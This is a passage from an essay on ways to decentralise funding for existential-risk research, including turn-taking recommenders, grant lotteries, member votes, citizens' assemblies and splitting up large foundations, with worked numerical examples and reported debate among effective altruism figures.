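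4. A computer program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it assigns a little of one recommender's budget to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the applicant has already received.
5. The recommenders see the result, discuss their disagreements and revise their figures. The program then runs again.
6. The funder makes any final adjustments and approves the grants.

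A simplified example shows why taking turns matters. Suppose two recommenders each have $100,000, and three projects each need exactly that amount. The table shows the value each recommender puts on each project.

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to make AI systems follow instructions | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A survey of experts | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| A study of how to verify a moratorium | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

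A committee that went by the average rating would fund the survey and the work on following instructions. If the recommenders take turns, the first funds the work on following instructions and the second funds the moratorium study, which the first thinks worthless. The survey gets nothing, although both quite like it.

This procedure protects unusual ideas better than a committee vote because a project needs only one enthusiastic supporter. Like adding more funders, it also raises the risk of funding a harmful project, though the discussion stage can reduce this risk.

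The procedure spreads judgement among the recommenders, but Tallinn keeps control of the money. How much variety it produces depends on whom the fund invites. The 2025 evaluators held clearly different views, and included supporters of a halt to superintelligence as well as Kasirzadeh. Lightcone Commons extends the idea by letting several donors choose whose evaluations to follow.

### Lotteries among sound applications

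*Doing EA Better* also suggested choosing projects at random, after reviewers had removed applications that were in bad faith or obviously poor. It said this would eliminate bias and counter the tendency of scientific funders to prefer safe, familiar work.

Suppose 100 applications pass the check and there is money for 20. Ten are for research on a moratorium, a subject the funder dislikes. A lottery would fund two of those ten on average, with about a 90% chance of funding at least one. A committee that disliked the subject might fund none of them.

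However, a lottery ignores everything reviewers know about a project's quality beyond whether it meets the minimum standard. If a lottery funds 20 of 100 eligible projects, and half of the 100 would do twice as much good as the others, the draw will pick about ten of each kind. A committee that could identify the better half would fund 20 of those and do a third more good, but one that couldn't would do no better than the lottery and would take longer. Lotteries therefore suit subjects where nobody can predict which sound project will succeed, and this is probably true of much early research on existential risk.

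A lottery also doesn't remove bias from the first check. If reviewers reject eight of the ten moratorium studies as obviously poor, the remaining two would together win only about 0.4 grants on average. The funder might reduce this problem by having people with opposing views do the check and accepting into the lottery any application that at least one of them thinks is sound.

### Votes by members

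The most disputed proposal was that the movement should make its funding decisions collectively within five years. Cremer wanted to start with small sums in a safe area and compare several methods, rather than put every grant to a vote of everyone. In each method, people would collect and weigh arguments in public and then vote. Subject experts would always take part, with appropriate weight, alongside a random sample of members or a wider group, depending on the decision. In a parallel experiment, randomly selected members would review an existing committee's decisions.

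One method she listed was quadratic voting. Each voter gets a fixed number of points, and casting *n* votes for a proposal uses *n*² points. With 100 points, someone can cast ten votes for one proposal or five votes for each of four. Voters can give more support to a proposal they care strongly about, but each additional vote for it uses more points than the last.

Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered collective funding but could not see who would get to vote. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had come to favour government by lottery. Rosenstein thought the only electorates that would work well were the residents of a place or the population of the whole world. Moskovitz feared that a group might join just to capture the money. He recalled that outsiders had almost taken over the environmentalist Sierra Club in San Francisco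 in 2015, though for an aim he shared.

One commenter suggested giving more votes to people with more "karma", the points readers award for contributions to the forum. Another estimated that a bright student with no interest in the movement could exploit this by imitating its members, probably earning 40 to 60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10, an hour's work would direct $400 to $600 to the student's favourite cause.

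*Doing EA Better* answered that voters could qualify in other ways, such as by giving away part of their income for several years or working for one of the movement's organisations. It also argued that a random jury would be hard to capture, because few people would spend years pretending to share the movement's aims for a small chance of being selected.

Simple arithmetic supports their point about juries. Suppose the movement has 5,000 genuine members, 500 of whom vote, and 600 infiltrators join. The infiltrators would win an open vote, but a jury of 30 drawn at random from all 5,600 people would contain about three of them. This works only if most of the genuine members selected agree to serve, and Moskovitz noted that a smaller pool would mean calling on people more often than they might like.

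Moskovitz also feared that voters would favour popular causes over neglected ones. His evidence was that Giving What We Can gave a climate fund its top rating. But other commenters pointed out that 12 funds had that rating and that the ratings reflected the views of evaluators the organisation trusted. The example is therefore not evidence of how members would vote.

Another objection was that members lack the expertise to allocate funding. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* argued that Karnofsky, Berger and their staff made better funding decisions than almost anyone else in the movement would, let alone a group chosen by lot. Cremer's plan partly answers this by including experts, but Moskovitz thought this made it start to resemble what Open Philanthropy already did. Its programme officers knew their subjects and consulted outside specialists, and forum users regularly and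 harshly criticised their decisions.

The resemblance is real, but Cremer's plan would give the critics votes. Expertise also matters more for some decisions than others. A specialist is better at judging whether an experiment will work, but has no special authority on whether a billion years without technological progress would be a catastrophe. A funder could leave the first kind of question to its staff and ask a jury about the second.

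One commenter proposed a test in which forum users would say each year how they would allocate Open Philanthropy's money. After five years, people could compare those choices with Open Philanthropy's grants, which the commenter expected to prefer. The test would cost little and might work well for health charities. For existential risk, though, nobody would know which grants had prevented a disaster, so the comparison would mainly show which choices the judges had come to like.

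### Experiments and permission

In her Vox essay, Cremer conceded that wider participation might create bureaucracy but argued for experimenting anyway. Local groups could try online tools for debate and voting. She wanted Open Philanthropy to fund a new research organisation that would collect the results, share the data and study when decentralised decisions work best and when central control is needed. The organisation could also test different ways of distributing its own grants. Cremer expected failures and wasted money, and wanted institutions to make their mistakes on a small scale.

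When the anonymous group asked Moskovitz how he would react to small experiments, he asked why they needed his blessing. He said that if the idea was good, they could raise money from other donors and set up a competitor. Open Philanthropy might support it if the competitor's grants looked good, he added.

A pilot doesn't need permission from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, but the people who want one may not be able to afford it. Most of them said they lived on savings or short-term jobs that depended on grants. If the pilot could grow only when Open Philanthropy liked its choices, Open Philanthropy would still control them. A grant fixed in advance, say $1 million a year for five years, would let the people running the pilot make choices that the funder disliked.

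Another commenter thought that present and democratic institutions would each have serious flaws, but that having both would be better than having one because the new ones might fund important work the old ones missed. Someone replied that this depends on whether they miss different things. If the voters missed the same things as the large funder, the experiment would take money from existing work without widening the range of research.

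### Citizens' assemblies and future people

Votes by members would still leave decisions about humanity to a small group. Berger thought the usual moral case for democracy supports control by a much wider public than a movement whose members choose to join. Another commenter added that political philosophers often defend democracy because states coerce people, which foundations don't do. Critics could answer that large donors influence everyone, but a further reply noted that this would justify control by the whole world. One participant said that a member of the movement has no better claim to decide how bed nets are distributed in Kenya than the Kenyans who use them.

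A citizens' assembly comes closer to meeting this objection. Organisers select a representative random sample of the public, present the evidence, give people time to discuss it and ask for a recommendation. *Doing EA Better* cites uses of the method from Ireland to Mongolia, though it mainly proposes assemblies of the movement's own members. Cremer pointed to a permanent assembly on climate policy in Brussels and proposed that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, hold assemblies on the risks of automation.

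An assembly is better suited to deciding which risks society should accept than to choosing among research proposals. It could consider, for example, what chance of disaster would be acceptable in return for AI that might cure many diseases. A funder could treat the answer as guidance and still let specialists choose the projects. But most of the assembly's evidence would come from existing researchers, so its organisers would need to invite people the main funders had not supported.

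People not yet born can't take part, a difficulty Hudson raised about *Democratising Risk*. In the discussion of collective funding, someone mentioned the Future Design movement, which proposes that some members of a decision-making body speak for future generations.

Giving future people representatives leaves open how many seats they should have. If seats were divided by population, even the low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would leave people alive today with less than one seat in a million. Any workable number of seats for the future is therefore a moral choice that people alive today have to make. The representatives would also have to guess what future people would want, and a transhumanist would guess differently from somebody who hoped humanity would live quietly on Earth for a billion years.

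An assembly can't get real consent from people who haven't been born, but a foundation's programme officers can't consult them either and have to rely on their own views of what would be good for them. The objection therefore doesn't show that a donor represents future people better.

### Breaking up a private foundation

All the reforms above would let donors keep their fortunes. *Doing EA Better*, as quoted in *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, went further, proposing that donors commit much of their wealth to bodies under the movement's control and that the large funders be split into smaller independent ones within three years.

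The writer's main reply is that Moskovitz and Tuna can listen to some members of a movement without owing the movement their money. The writer also asked what the critics would do if the couple refused. The critics could urge organisations to reject the money, but the writer argued that this would put dozens or hundreds of people's jobs at risk and show potential donors how the movement treated its most generous supporter. The writer was willing to see members gain influence over EA Funds, which is more of a community project than a private foundation is.

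A commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* called the title claim "pretty inaccurate" because people who work for charities have contributed too. Suppose two programmers could each earn $300,000 at a technology company. The first takes the job and donates $150,000. The second works for a safety organisation for $100,000, giving up $200,000. Only the first decides where the donation goes, even though the second has given up more. The commenter thought control should reflect both contributions and suggested a 70/30 split in donors' favour.

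This is a good argument that donors have a duty to listen to workers, but a less convincing one that workers have a claim to part of Moskovitz's money, since he never agreed to such an exchange. Moskovitz said his own interest in more democratic decisions was partly selfish, because he disliked having the responsibility even when he left most of the choices to Berger.

Even if ownership determines who may break up a foundation, it is unclear what a breakup would involve. A government can order a company to sell a division, but a foundation has no competing shareholders to sell it to. The donor could divide the staff into separate teams. In 2023 Open Philanthropy already had two halves under different chief executives, but making them separate organisations would not have helped existential risk researchers much, because only one half dealt with their subject.

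A more useful proposal, from one commenter, was to divide Moskovitz's assets among several legal entities, two or three of which would fund work on existential risk. These would have separate offices and deliberately different approaches. Each would also need money that Moskovitz could not take back and a board that he did not appoint each year, because otherwise they would all still have to please him.

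Making the new foundations permanently independent would be expensive. If they spent 5% of their assets each year, they would need $8 billion to match the $400 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. That is most of the roughly $10 billion that Good Ventures held in late 2025. Committing $100 million a year for four years to each of two foundations would cost $800 million and give researchers two new places to apply for funding, but only until the money ran out.

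Some opponents of collective control were open to this kind of separation. One wrote that an independent grantmaker as trustworthy as Karnofsky or Berger would reduce conflicts of interest while keeping decisions with skilled people. A funder can therefore be split up without giving experts' decisions to voters, although *Doing EA Better* proposed both.

### What researchers signed

Researchers also tried to widen the field themselves. The 2023 Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies, which Futerman coordinated, committed its signatories to helping make the field more pluralistic by encouraging neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, respecting people whom the field does not usually count as experts, and creating opportunities outside the United States and Northern Europe. The signatories also wrote that a few actors and funders should not decide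 which approaches get support.

Not every signatory endorsed every point, and the statement included no budget, deadline or procedure. A commenter who asked which views were missing complained that it won easy approval while containing nothing specific. Futerman answered that the statement was deliberately vague because the signatories wanted to declare an intention, start a discussion and let a more varied community work out the details.

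When pressed for examples, he suggested that researchers map how one failure causes another and look for the best place to intervene, or study the organisations that create the most risk and how to reduce their power. He also wanted a political philosophy of existential risk in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the conservative thinker who distrusted sudden change. That proposal doesn't fit the accusation that pluralism was a disguise for left-wing politics. Futerman thought that if people working on AI had talked more with people working on geoengineering, they would have considered a halt to AI development much earlier.

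His examples are specific enough that a funder could invite proposals on each. They are a better answer than the statement to the charge of vagueness about research, but they don't cover how to divide the power to fund it.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published its own statement on pluralism, which called for considering a range of views both to understand global catastrophic risk and to find constructive ways of reducing it. The institute expected a variety of views on any important public issue.

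A broader group signed a set of principles at Cambridge in March 2024. CSER (2024) listed 27 names in support, only three of which had been on the pluralism statement. Kemp signed, as did Ord, whose book Kemp and Cremer had criticised, and Tallinn, one of the field's main funders. The principles begin with past mistakes. Eminent academics predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and others warned that humanity would "degenerate". The campaigns that followed greatly harmed people whom experts considered unfit to have children.

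The signatories concluded that people who warn of catastrophe must be open about their evidence and reasoning and accountable for how they reach their conclusions. They wanted scientific methods and peer review to identify and measure new threats, but thought everyone should have a say in how society responds. Cremer and Kemp similarly thought researchers should put policy proposals before citizens.

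The principles include nothing about who pays for research, so Tallinn could sign them without changing how his fund works. The public can have a say in how society responds to a threat even if a panel he finances decides who gets to study it.
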